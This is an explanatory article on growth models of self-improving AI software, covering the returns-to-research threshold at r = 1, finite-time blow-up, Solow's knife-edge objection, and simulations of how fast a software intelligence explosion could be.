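# The threshold at unit returns in models of self-improving AI software

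## How models of self-improving AI software are built

Economists and AI researchers use a few related mathematical models to study what would happen if AI systems took over improving AI software. The models hold the number of computer chips constant and let only the software change, meaning the algorithms, training methods, data and code that turn computing power into useful work. Better software lets the AI systems do more research, which improves the software further. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress accelerates without more chips or human researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, calls this outcome a software intelligence explosion. If the loop is too weak, software keeps improving, but each gain takes longer than the one before.

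Modellers single out software mainly because it can be improved quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips require years of manufacturing and construction before they can be used, whereas an improved AI system can be used for further research almost at once.

### Software efficiency and the research workforce

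The central quantity in these models is software efficiency, written A, which is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of computing power yields. For example, volunteers have improved the open-source chess program Stockfish for years, and later versions need less computing time to play at the same strength. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) counts that saving as a gain in software efficiency. If a new version plays as well as the previous one with half the computation, A has doubled.

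AI systems are harder to score than chess programs because they improve in two ways. A new system may do what the old one did with less computation, or it may do things the old one could not do at all. These gains overlap in practice, since a developer who finds a more efficient training method can use the computation it saves to train a larger and more capable system. By Forethought's convention, a gain in capability counts as one doubling of software if it raises the AI's total cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This convention defines a doubling but provides no way to measure one, and Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to weigh the two kinds of gain in A.

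Better software acts like a larger workforce because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers at once. For example, if a data centre can run 1,000 AI researchers and someone halves the computation each one needs, the same machines can run 2,000.

The initial workforce of AI researchers could be large, but its size is very uncertain. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being the word or word fragment in which language models read and write. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's workday. Together these figures imply 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate also assumes that a system as good as a human expert would need no more computation to run than present systems do, which may not hold at first. Forethought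 considers early systems that need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. The models use the proportion between software efficiency and workforce, so doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce.

### The law of motion

The models then need a rule for how much improvement a given amount of research buys. Nearly all of them borrow one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Applied to software it reads:

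dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency rises. E is research effort, the quantity of research labour at work at a given moment, whether people or AI systems supply it. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace and depends on the units. Dividing both sides by A gives a version that is easier to read, with the proportional growth rate of efficiency on the left:

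(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. They call this the "stepping on toes" effect. With λ at 0.5, a laboratory would need four times the researchers to double its speed. Erdil and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier estimates that found the effect to be fairly strong. The equation also allows λ above 1, which would describe a field where researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

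The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. At β = 0 they become no harder, and a team of constant size delivers the same percentage gain every year. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is this case, with λ equal to 1. At β = 1 the same team's percentage growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles, because the team keeps adding the same absolute amount to a growing total. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues presented evidence from the US economy and several industries that ideas get harder to find, which fits a β above zero.

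There are some reasons to accept this form for software, but they are not overwhelming. Forethought argues that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work, and that a good idea tends to improve software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Together these imply that each doubling of total work produces a constant number of doublings in efficiency. Similarly, in manufacturing, the cost of transistors and of solar panels has fallen by a fairly regular percentage with each doubling of the total number produced, over several orders of magnitude. But that is evidence about production more than about research, and Forethought itself describes most of its case for the form as speculative or indirect. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than the growth that people studying an intelligence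 explosion want to model.

### Returns to research effort

The two exponents pull in opposite directions, and their ratio

r = λ / β

is what Bloom and colleagues named the returns to research effort. In words, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

Suppose a small company has put ten person-years into a program that plans delivery routes. If r = 2, doubling the total to twenty person-years doubles the program's efficiency twice, so it plans four times as many routes on the same computer. If r were 0.5, the company would have to quadruple its total effort, to forty person-years, to double the number of routes.

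Improvements get harder even when r is 2. The company's next fourfold gain takes another twenty person-years, and the one after that takes forty. A team of constant size therefore improves the software at a falling percentage rate, whatever the value of r, as long as β is above zero. The team has to grow to keep the rate steady.

The link between the ratio and cumulative effort comes straight from the law of motion. With λ equal to 1, multiplying both sides by A^(β−1) and adding up over time gives

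A^β = A₀^β + βθ × (total effort since the start)

where A₀ is the starting efficiency. Once the total effort is large enough to swamp the starting term, A grows in proportion to that total raised to the power 1/β, which is r. For other values of λ the same reading holds as long as research effort grows at a steady percentage rate. In that situation Erdil and colleagues describe r as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A field whose research workforce grows by 5% a year while its efficiency grows by 10% has an r of about 2.

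Researchers can try to estimate r before AI does any research, because r is a property of the problem. It measures how fast software improves with effort, and the record of work by human programmers and scientists contains information about that.

### Closing the loop

In the law of motion by itself, research effort comes from outside. A company hires people, E goes up, and software improves faster. The model becomes one of self-improvement only with a second equation, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* states as

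E = cA

Here c is the stock of computing power, which does not change over time. Research labour equals c multiplied by the work the software gets out of each unit of computing power. The equation has no term for human researchers, so AI does all the research.

Forethought illustrates the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers, who together write two papers a month. The time to the next doubling depends on how many papers it takes, and diminishing returns raise that number. In the equations, too, the rate at which A improves now depends on A itself. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if r is below one, and published estimates of r fall on both sides of one.

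The closing assumption also fixes the scale on which A is measured, which the law of motion alone leaves open. If A were the square of software efficiency instead of efficiency itself, the law would keep the same form, but β would halve and r would double, even though the software itself would be no different. The value r = 1 is special only if doubling A doubles the AI research labour that the chips can supply.

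Runtime efficiency, the saving in computation needed to run a system of given ability, makes E proportional to A almost by definition. The same is not true of training efficiency, the saving in computation needed to create such a system, because a developer who trains more efficiently on the same chips gets a more capable AI researcher rather than a second copy of the old one. To keep E proportional to A in that case, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises linearly with the gain in efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption could well be too cautious, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to do the work of one genius.

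Holding computing power constant is also a simplification. AI companies keep buying chips, which adds research labour beyond what software alone provides, so Epoch AI describes the assumption as conservative in this respect. Forethought also expects hardware to grow, but leaves that growth out to see what software could do unaided. The model's only input is cognitive labour, whereas real AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Epoch AI warns that if better software does not greatly reduce the computing power those experiments need, the simple model overstates the case for runaway progress.

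### Where the models come from

The idea is much older than the equations. Alan Turing speculated in 1951 about machines that would outstrip human thought. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its usual form: designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't account for how much harder each machine is to design than the last, and nobody can tell whether the sequence speeds up or peters out without knowing this.

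Models of self-improving AI software take their measure of returns to research from the economics of growth. Romer's 1990 model treated technology as the product of deliberate research. Jones added diminishing returns in 1995, and models of his type can explain why growth in rich countries stayed roughly constant through the twentieth century while the number of researchers multiplied.

Other economists then put AI into growth models. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) traces this work from a 2001 analysis by Robin Hanson to a 2018 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. In Hanson's analysis, machine intelligence raises economic growth from about 4% a year towards the rate at which computing improves. Aghion and colleagues found that automating research could raise growth rates and, under certain conditions, produce a singularity, in which output becomes infinite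 in finite time. They also found that essential tasks that are hard to automate could hold growth down even when machines do nearly everything else.

Those models concerned the output of whole economies. Tom Davidson applied the same tools to AI development in a 2023 report on how quickly AI might advance once it can do most human work. Epoch AI credits Davidson with the term "software singularity" for the case where computing power does not grow. The approach lacked estimates for software until 2024, when Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's law to Stockfish and several other kinds of program. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report combined those estimates with the feedback loop a year later. The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, is written for policymakers and keeps the same two equations in its supplement.

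### How much of AI research AI did in 2026

By the laboratories' own figures, AI was doing a large and fast-growing part of AI research by late 2026, but far from all of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that the company's model Claude, supervised by people, led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in the company's research organisation, though people still set the priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

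Outsiders can check such figures only in part. METR, an evaluation organisation, examined internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In any case, the simple model, E = cA, assumes that research is fully automated, with the human share already at zero.

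## Why growth changes type when returns cross one

Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the team of AI researchers. If the next doubling takes less than twice the work of the last one, the larger team finishes it sooner and progress speeds up. If it takes more than twice the work, progress slows down.

### The toy model

For example, in Forethought's toy model, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. The papers reduce the computation each researcher needs but don't make researchers write faster.

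Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, so the team needs 2 papers, then 6, then 18. Two researchers write the six papers in 3 months, and four researchers write the eighteen in 4.5 months. The work triples while the team only doubles, so each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last.

Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. After the first two papers the team needs three more, which two researchers write in 1.5 months. The next doubling takes a little over a month. Each one is a quarter shorter than the last, and the total time is

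2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite value, so efficiency in the toy model passes every finite level within eight months.

Between these cases lies the one where each doubling takes exactly twice the papers of the last. The team and the work then grow in step, and every doubling takes two months for ever. The cases look alike at first, since each begins with the same two-month doubling, but they are far apart after ten doublings, which is roughly a thousandfold gain:

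| Papers for each doubling, compared with the last | Returns to research effort (r) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.63 | 1.5 | about 19 years |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 20 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.71 | 0.75 | 7.5 months |

The values of r follow from the law of motion. Researchers in the toy model don't slow each other down, so λ is 1 and r is 1/β. Each doubling then takes 2^β times as much work as the last. If that factor is 3, β is 1.58 and r is 0.63.

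The slowing case is known as a fizzle, a term Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The name is slightly misleading because growth slows but never stops. In the top row, the first thousandfold gain takes 19 years and the second takes almost 1,100 more, and a third eventually follows.

### The general case

The toy model keeps the team at a fixed size until a doubling is complete, and it leaves out the duplicated work of a large team. The general case needs neither simplification. It starts from the law of motion, dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) E^λ, and the closing equation E = cA, which makes research effort proportional to software efficiency. Putting the second into the first gives

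dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The constants θ and c^λ can go into a single constant k. The difference λ − β also deserves its own symbol, ε (epsilon), the acceleration exponent. Then

dA/dt = k A^(1+ε)

and the proportional growth rate, which is the left side divided by A, is

g = k A^ε

Doubling A multiplies the proportional growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce has doubled, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas have become harder to find. The net effect is a factor of 2^ε, where ε = λ − β. As software improves, proportional growth therefore speeds up if ε is positive and slows down if ε is negative.

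The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so λ equals rβ and

ε = β (r − 1)

The threshold is at r = 1 because, as long as β is above zero, ε is positive when r is above one and negative when r is below one.

To find the path over time, divide both sides of the equation for dA/dt by A^(1+ε) and add up from the start to time t. This gives

(A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε)) / ε = k t

where A₀ is the starting efficiency. With g₀ = k A₀^ε for the initial growth rate, the solution is

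A(t) = A₀ (1 − ε g₀ t)^(−1/ε)

The formula is easier to understand through the growth rate, which obeys

1/g = 1/g₀ − ε t

1/g is proportional to the time a doubling would take at the current growth rate, and it changes by the same amount every month. It falls to zero on a definite date if ε is positive and rises without limit if ε is negative. In the second case, each doubling takes longer than the last, but growth never stops.

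When r is below one, software efficiency grows like a power of time. At ε = −0.5, it eventually grows with the square of the time elapsed. At ε = −1, it grows linearly, with the same absolute gain every month. Below −1, the absolute gains shrink over time, but efficiency still eventually exceeds any fixed level.

For r equal to one, ε is zero and the growth rate stays at g₀. The solution becomes the ordinary exponential, A₀ e^(g₀t).

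For r above one, the bracket in the formula shrinks to zero at

t* = 1 / (ε g₀)

and A grows without bound as that date approaches. This is a finite-time blow-up, and for an equation of this form the growth leading up to it is hyperbolic. An exponential also passes every finite level eventually, but there is no single date by which it has passed them all.

The length of each doubling compared with the last, which the toy model found by counting papers, also has a general formula. Call this ratio q. Then

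q = 2^(−ε)

and the doublings form a geometric series, as they do in the toy model. When q is below 1, the time to the blow-up is the length of the first doubling divided by 1 − q, which is another way of writing 1/(ε g₀).

Hardly anyone working on these models takes the infinity literally, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anybody does. Ord treats t* as a date before which something missing from the model, such as a ceiling on software efficiency, must start to limit growth. A hyperbola can still describe growth well until that happens. Michael Kremer, for example, fitted a model with hyperbolic growth to the history of human population, in which the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the number of people. That pattern was useful over a very long period, even though population growth has since slowed.

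### The same returns can give different speeds

In this model, r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on β. In the equation ε = β(r − 1), r determines the sign of ε and β scales its size. In a field with r = 1.5 and β = 1, ε is 0.5 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. In a field with the same r but a β of 0.2, ε is 0.1 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the last.

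Epoch AI notes that θ affects the pace of growth but not its type. The same is true of c, the stock of computing power, as long as it stays fixed. Twice as many chips would multiply the growth rate at any given efficiency by 2^λ and shorten every doubling of efficiency by that factor, but growth that would have fizzled out would still do so.

Chan and colleagues worked through an example using averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The acceleration exponent is then 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress alone takes to double the efficiency of training AI systems.

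They then asked when progress would be ten times as fast as at the start. Each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.31, so a tenfold increase takes about 8.5 doublings. To keep the sum simple they counted nine:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point the software would make as much progress in about five weeks as it would in a year at the starting pace. The continuous formula also gives 17 months, with efficiency up about 370-fold, and puts the blow-up two months later, at 19 months. Whatever the value of ε, the growth rate reaches ten times its initial value when nine tenths of the time to the blow-up has passed.

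Halving both parameters, to a λ of 0.70 and a β of 0.505, leaves the returns at about 1.39 but lowers ε to 0.195, so each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up then comes after about 32 months instead of 17. It also requires much more software progress, roughly 17 doublings, or a gain of more than 100,000-fold.

It is easier to estimate r from historical data than to estimate λ and β separately. If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, every pair of λ and β with the right ratio r fits the data equally well. So even if the data showed for certain whether progress would accelerate, the date of the tenfold speed-up could remain uncertain by years.

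The 17-month figure also depends on the starting pace, because every duration in the calculation is proportional to the length of the first doubling. Chan and colleagues took that length from current progress, as if handing research over to AI made no immediate difference. But Forethought guesses that software might be doubling every month or two once AI has taken over the research. If the first doubling took 1.5 months, the tenfold increase on that starting pace would come in under six months.

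The other choice, a λ of 1.40, is more suspect. It implies that twice as many researchers working at once make progress 2.6 times as fast. This λ is outside the usual range, and Ord defines λ as at most 1. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the forces that work against an intelligence explosion, and they give no reason in their calculation why a larger team should gain more than it loses to duplication.

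The effect of setting λ to 1 depends on whether r or β is held fixed. If r stays at 1.39, β has to fall to 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. Keeping β at 1.01 instead lowers r to 0.99, and the speed-up never happens because each doubling takes 0.7% longer than the last. The first adjustment is fairer, since refitting the data with λ held at 1 would also change β, but the second shows that an r only slightly below one is enough to prevent the speed-up.

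The notation also differs between these papers. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, written 1 + ε here, rather than for the returns, λ/β. Both quantities equal one at the threshold. They also agree whenever β is 1, as it is in the parameters that Chan and colleagues used, where both are about 1.39. Otherwise they differ. Halving both λ and β leaves the returns at 1.39 but lowers Ord's r to about 1.2. In the toy model's fizzle, the returns are 0.63 and Ord's r is 0.42.

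### The exact case of r = 1

People often extend a trend by assuming that steady exponential growth will continue. If computing power is fixed and AI does all the research, growth stays exponential only when r is exactly one. Economists call this a knife-edge result, meaning that it holds at only one value of a parameter.

In *Takeoff speed simple asymptotics in a toy model*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth describes a system that does research at a rate proportional to its intelligence, which is a function of all the research done so far. If intelligence is proportional to the research total raised to a power, that power corresponds to r. Roth found that any power below one gives only polynomial growth, and concluded that an exponential intelligence explosion would need research to have no diminishing returns at all, which seemed unlikely. But Hadi Elzayn pointed out to Roth that a power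 even slightly above one makes intelligence infinite in a finite time.

The discussion under Roth's post centered on whether a power above or below one should count as normal. Roth had treated a power of one as the optimistic extreme. A commenter replied that clever tricks more often raise efficiency by a percentage, say 10%, than by a fixed amount, and that the semiconductor industry's output had grown faster than its research spending, which suggests a power above one. Roth accepted that percentage gains made linear feedback more plausible. The phrase "diminishing returns" can't settle the question, because in the toy model's explosion every doubling takes more papers than the last even though r is 1.71.

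The economist Robert Solow had made a similar objection in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994) to models from the 1980s in which an economy could grow forever by accumulating capital, including skills and knowledge as well as machines. These models needed constant returns to capital, meaning that 10% more capital had to produce 10% more output, however much capital there already was. Robert Lucas, who had built one of the models, had acknowledged that slightly diminishing returns would rule out permanent growth, but Solow had not seen anyone acknowledge what slightly increasing returns would do.

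Solow let a country invest a fraction s of its output, which is K^(1+h) when its capital is K. Capital then grows according to

dK/dt = s K^(1+h)

This is the equation for self-improving software with different letters, and h does the work of ε. Solow set h at 0.05. With that value, 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output, a departure from constant returns so small that economists might be unable to detect it. If the country invests a tenth of its output and its capital equals about one year's output, the blow-up comes after

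1 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 200 years

A country like Germany or France would then have infinite output. "They should live so long," Solow remarked.

The figure of 200 years depends on the assumed ratio of capital to output. If capital were three years' output, which is closer to the usual figure for a rich country, the blow-up would come after 600 years. Solow's argument doesn't depend on the exact date. A defender of constant returns could call the blow-up harmless if it were a million years away, but h would then have to be about 0.00001, and nobody could tell such an economy from one with exactly constant returns. Solow thought one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to count on that much luck, and called constant returns "a very nonrobust assumption".

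Software could leave the knife-edge much faster than Solow's economy. Capital in Solow's example initially grows by 10% a year, whereas the software in Chan and colleagues' calculation initially doubles every 4.5 months. With the same exponent of 0.05, the software would reach its blow-up in about eleven years.

The models of self-improving software don't need r to equal one, so Solow's objection doesn't refute them. But the objection does count against expecting the present trend to continue unchanged after full automation, with no additional chips and no human direction. For that to happen, returns to software research would have to equal exactly one, and the law of motion gives no reason why they should.

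Forethought suggests two ways people could steer progress to keep it near the knife-edge at unit returns. They might react to events, putting up barriers when AI seems to be advancing too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns as COVID rates rose and fell. Or they might adopt a policy of holding growth at a constant exponential rate. The lockdown comparison suggests that under the reactive approach, growth would fluctuate and be constant only on average.

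Several proposals for governing AI research amount to speed limits of this kind. Forethought suggests that companies commit not to exceed some pace, such as five times the recent rate of software progress, unless they have particular safeguards in place. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period.

A speed limit would restrict how much research people allow without changing r. Under the law of motion, research effort must grow in proportion to A^(1/r) to keep the growth rate constant. If r is above one, the AI workforce grows faster than that, so a rising share of it has to stand idle or do something else. At r = 1.39, a company could use only about 82% of its AI researchers for software after the first doubling of A and about 15% after the tenth. As the company left more potential progress unused, it would presumably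 be more tempted to break the limit.

If r is below one, growth slows even with every AI researcher at work, so holding some back achieves nothing. Keeping growth steady would take more labour than better software provides. At r = 0.7, for example, the company would need about 35% more chips for every doubling of efficiency to make up the shortfall.

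## How much the threshold matters over months or years

Returns of 0.99 and 1.01 lead to opposite outcomes in the long run, but they can produce almost the same growth over a year or two. Suppose AI takes over all software research, λ is 1, and efficiency first doubles after six months. After a year, the software is 3.98 times as efficient as at the start if r is 0.99, and 4.02 times if r is 1.01.

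When r is only just above one, the blow-up is still far off. On the same assumptions, it is about 720 years away at r = 1.001, 73 years at 1.01 and 8 years at 1.1. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the model in which improvements arrive at random times. They found that, because the waits near one are so long, someone who knew that r was above one but couldn't rule out values arbitrarily close to one would be certain that the blow-up was coming, yet would calculate an infinite average wait.

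### Gains within a year

The solution formula shows why so little happens at the threshold itself. Over a period T that ends before any blow-up, it gives

ln(A(T)/A₀) = −(1/ε) ln(1 − ε g₀T)

and as long as ε g₀T is small, this is approximately

ln(A(T)/A₀) ≈ g₀T + ½ ε (g₀T)²

Here g₀T is the growth that would accumulate if the initial growth rate never changed. It is measured in natural logarithms, so each doubling adds 0.69. Returns affect only the second term, through ε, and that term passes smoothly through zero as r passes one.

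The second term contains a square because the growth rate moves gradually away from its initial value and the effect adds up, just as the distance covered by a steadily accelerating car includes a term in the square of time. If twice as much growth accumulates, whether from waiting twice as long or from starting twice as fast, the logarithm of the outcome becomes four times as sensitive to ε.

The table shows a year's gain for three values of r, again with λ equal to 1, so that ε is 1 − 1/r:

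| Returns (r) | Acceleration exponent (ε) | Gain in a year if the first doubling takes six months | Gain in a year if the first doubling takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 3.8 times | 430 times |
| 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 times | 4,100 times |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 4.2 times | 2 million times |

With the slower start, raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 adds about 10% to the year's gain, which is too little to detect with current measurements. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency for language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over one year, that interval corresponds to gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

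With the faster start, the same change in r multiplies the year's gain by about 4,700. The approximation no longer works at r = 1.1, because by the end of the year the blow-up is only about four months away.

All three rows in the table have the same first doubling time, which is slightly different from having the same initial growth rate. Li and colleagues point out that the distinction affects the dates. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the blow-up moves from 19 months to 16.7 if the 4.5 months describes only the initial growth rate, not the first doubling time. Giving the rows the same initial growth rate would widen the range in the six-month column to between 3.6 and 4.4 times, and raise the table's largest figure to about 5.5 million.

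### Fast progress with returns below one

Progress that eventually fizzles can still be fast at first. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double once AI has taken over the research. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings improve software about 30-fold in roughly 300 days. The continuous formula gives a gain of about 46-fold over the full first year, but only about fourfold in the second.

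Forethought estimates that the first year's gain would be about as large as the yearly improvement of today's best AI systems, including what they gain from more chips and spending, though it calls the comparison incredibly rough. If the comparison is even approximately right, AI that can already do all AI research would keep improving at about the present rate for a year or so, even if the supply of chips were frozen when it took over the research.

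The initial speed of improvement can easily matter more than which side of the threshold r is on. After one year, a fizzle with r = 0.7 and a one-month first doubling has reached more than ten times the software level of an explosion with r = 1.1 and a six-month first doubling. The explosion catches up more than three and a half years after the start.

But high returns make a large difference when the first doubling is fast. Forethought also describes a case where the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 63% as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of 3. The later doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 days and so on, and the blow-up comes in under three months unless r falls first.

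Ord makes a similar point about danger without using any particular value of r. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the curve of progress would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of advances. Even without a feedback loop, companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

### The economists' objection to the long run

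Growth economists have argued about whether a model's long-run behaviour is the right thing to study. In *The Long‐Run implications of Growth Theories*, Temple (2003) argues that the traditional emphasis on long-run outcomes is often misguided. Temple thinks it leads researchers to pay too much attention to knife-edge assumptions, and that they may end up with models, or readings of the evidence, that aren't wholly sensible.

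Lant Pritchett made a practical version of this complaint in F&D (2006), the International Monetary Fund's magazine. The growth models of the 1980s and 1990s dealt with the very long run and with incentives for inventing new technology. Most developing countries instead wanted to restart growth within a few years and to catch up by adopting existing technology.

Cooray responded to Pritchett by measuring growth before an economy reaches its long-run rate, using data from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and an extended version of Solow's 1956 growth model. In the original model, a country that invests a larger share of its output grows faster, but only temporarily. Cooray found that investment affected growth much more in the short to medium term than in the long run, and that this effect persisted, so an economist who judged policies only by permanent growth would have missed most of the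 benefit.

The same reasoning applies to software. Learning that r is 0.9 would settle whether progress eventually slows down, but it wouldn't help much in predicting how good AI will be in two years. Knowing the initial pace would usually help more.

However, software may reach its long run very quickly. If it doubles every month, it grows as much in one year as an economy growing at 3% a year does in about 280 years. A one-year forecast would then cover what an economist would call the very long run, so the threshold would matter even over that period. If the first doubling takes one month, the thirtieth comes after 14 months when r is 1.1 and after almost 1,800 years when r is 0.7.

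### How much room software has to improve

Those calculations assume that software can double thirty times, a billion-fold improvement, before it reaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is much lower, the paths have less room to separate. The next table gives the time to reach two possible ceilings, as a multiple of the length of the first doubling, on the assumption that nothing slows progress on the way up:

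| Improvement available before the ceiling | Time at r = 0.9 | Time at r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 14.5 | 7.7 |
| 30 doublings (about a billion-fold) | 113 | 14 |

If the first doubling takes a month and the ceiling is ten doublings away, software reaches it in about 14 months at r = 0.9 and 8 months at r = 1.1. That half-year difference could matter a great deal to a government or a rival company, but software reaches the same ceiling either way. If the ceiling is thirty doublings away, reaching it takes more than nine years at r = 0.9 and 14 months at r = 1.1. The threshold therefore matters most when progress starts fast and the ceiling is far away.

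Ord lists several reasons why AI might stop improving. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system for long. The best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm of another kind. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, and the AI system that starts the process may have limitations that its successors inherit. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence.

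Limits also change what the threshold means. Li and colleagues note that if the rate at which improvements arrive levels off at some maximum, there is no blow-up, whatever r was at the start. In practice, then, r = 1 separates periods of acceleration from periods of slowdown, and Chan and colleagues add that acceleration lasts only while r stays above one.

### A simulation with falling returns

Returns would presumably fall before software reached its ceiling. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates this. The simulation starts when an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person. Computing power stays fixed from then on. Each time software doubles, r falls by the same amount, reaching zero at the ceiling.

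Progress accelerates until r has fallen to one. If r starts at r₀, that happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between the start and the ceiling. The fraction is 1/11 for an initial r of 1.1, 1/6 for 1.2 and 2/3 for 3. So in this model, too, returns slightly above one don't have dramatic consequences, because progress speeds up for only a short stretch before it slows down.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, picking four inputs at random from these ranges:

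| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Initial returns (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, which plays the part of λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Most of Davidson and Houlden's evidence on the immediate speed-up pointed to a factor of more than 8. In one survey, five AI researchers gave overall estimates equivalent to a factor of about 10 for software, while their estimates for separate sources of speed-up implied a factor of 28. A simple economic calculation gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements by the time of the speed-up.

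The distance to the ceiling is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI systems able to automate the research will need 100 to a million times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. They then list ways AI could learn more efficiently than people do. For example, an AI system could learn from far more data than a person meets in a lifetime, and nearly all of it could be relevant and well presented. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of between 10 thousand and 100 trillion. They cut the upper figure to 10 billion because some of the gains may overlap.

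Together, the two steps imply that training could become between a million and 10 million billion times more efficient, a gain of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective training computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat each factor of ten as a year of progress. They acknowledge that the largest past gain Epoch AI reports is much smaller, about 100-fold over three years for the language model GPT-2.

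The results are also stated in years of progress at the recent rate, counting software and hardware together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently to produce three years of progress in one year. In their simulation, three years of progress in one year has a probability of about 60%, and ten years of progress in one year has a probability of about 20%.

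One way to see how much r contributes is to imagine that software simply keeps its initial speed, with no acceleration, no slowdown and no ceiling. The assumed range for the immediate speed-up then determines the probabilities by itself:

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Software speed-up needed | Probability at constant speed | Probability in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years within one year | 6 times | 60% | 57% |
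| 10 years within one year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years within four months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years within four months | 60 times | 0% | 12% |

The feedback loop makes almost no difference to the probability of three years of progress in one year. The runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out, and the probability depends mostly on how much faster research becomes on the first day. The close match for ten years of progress in one year is partly a coincidence. In 40% of runs, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away. That alone would reduce the probability from 17% to about 10%, but acceleration brings it back up.

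Over four months, by contrast, acceleration doubles the chance of three years' progress and accounts for the whole chance of ten years' progress, which no run could achieve at its initial speed. Better estimates of the immediate speed-up would help policymakers more than better estimates of r if they mainly want to know whether AI will make several years' progress in one year, but they need to know r if they are preparing for a decade of advances in a few months.

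Davidson and Houlden also conclude that thirty years of progress in one year would require either a much higher ceiling or a fundamentally new approach to AI. This follows from their assumptions, since no run has more than 16 years of progress available.

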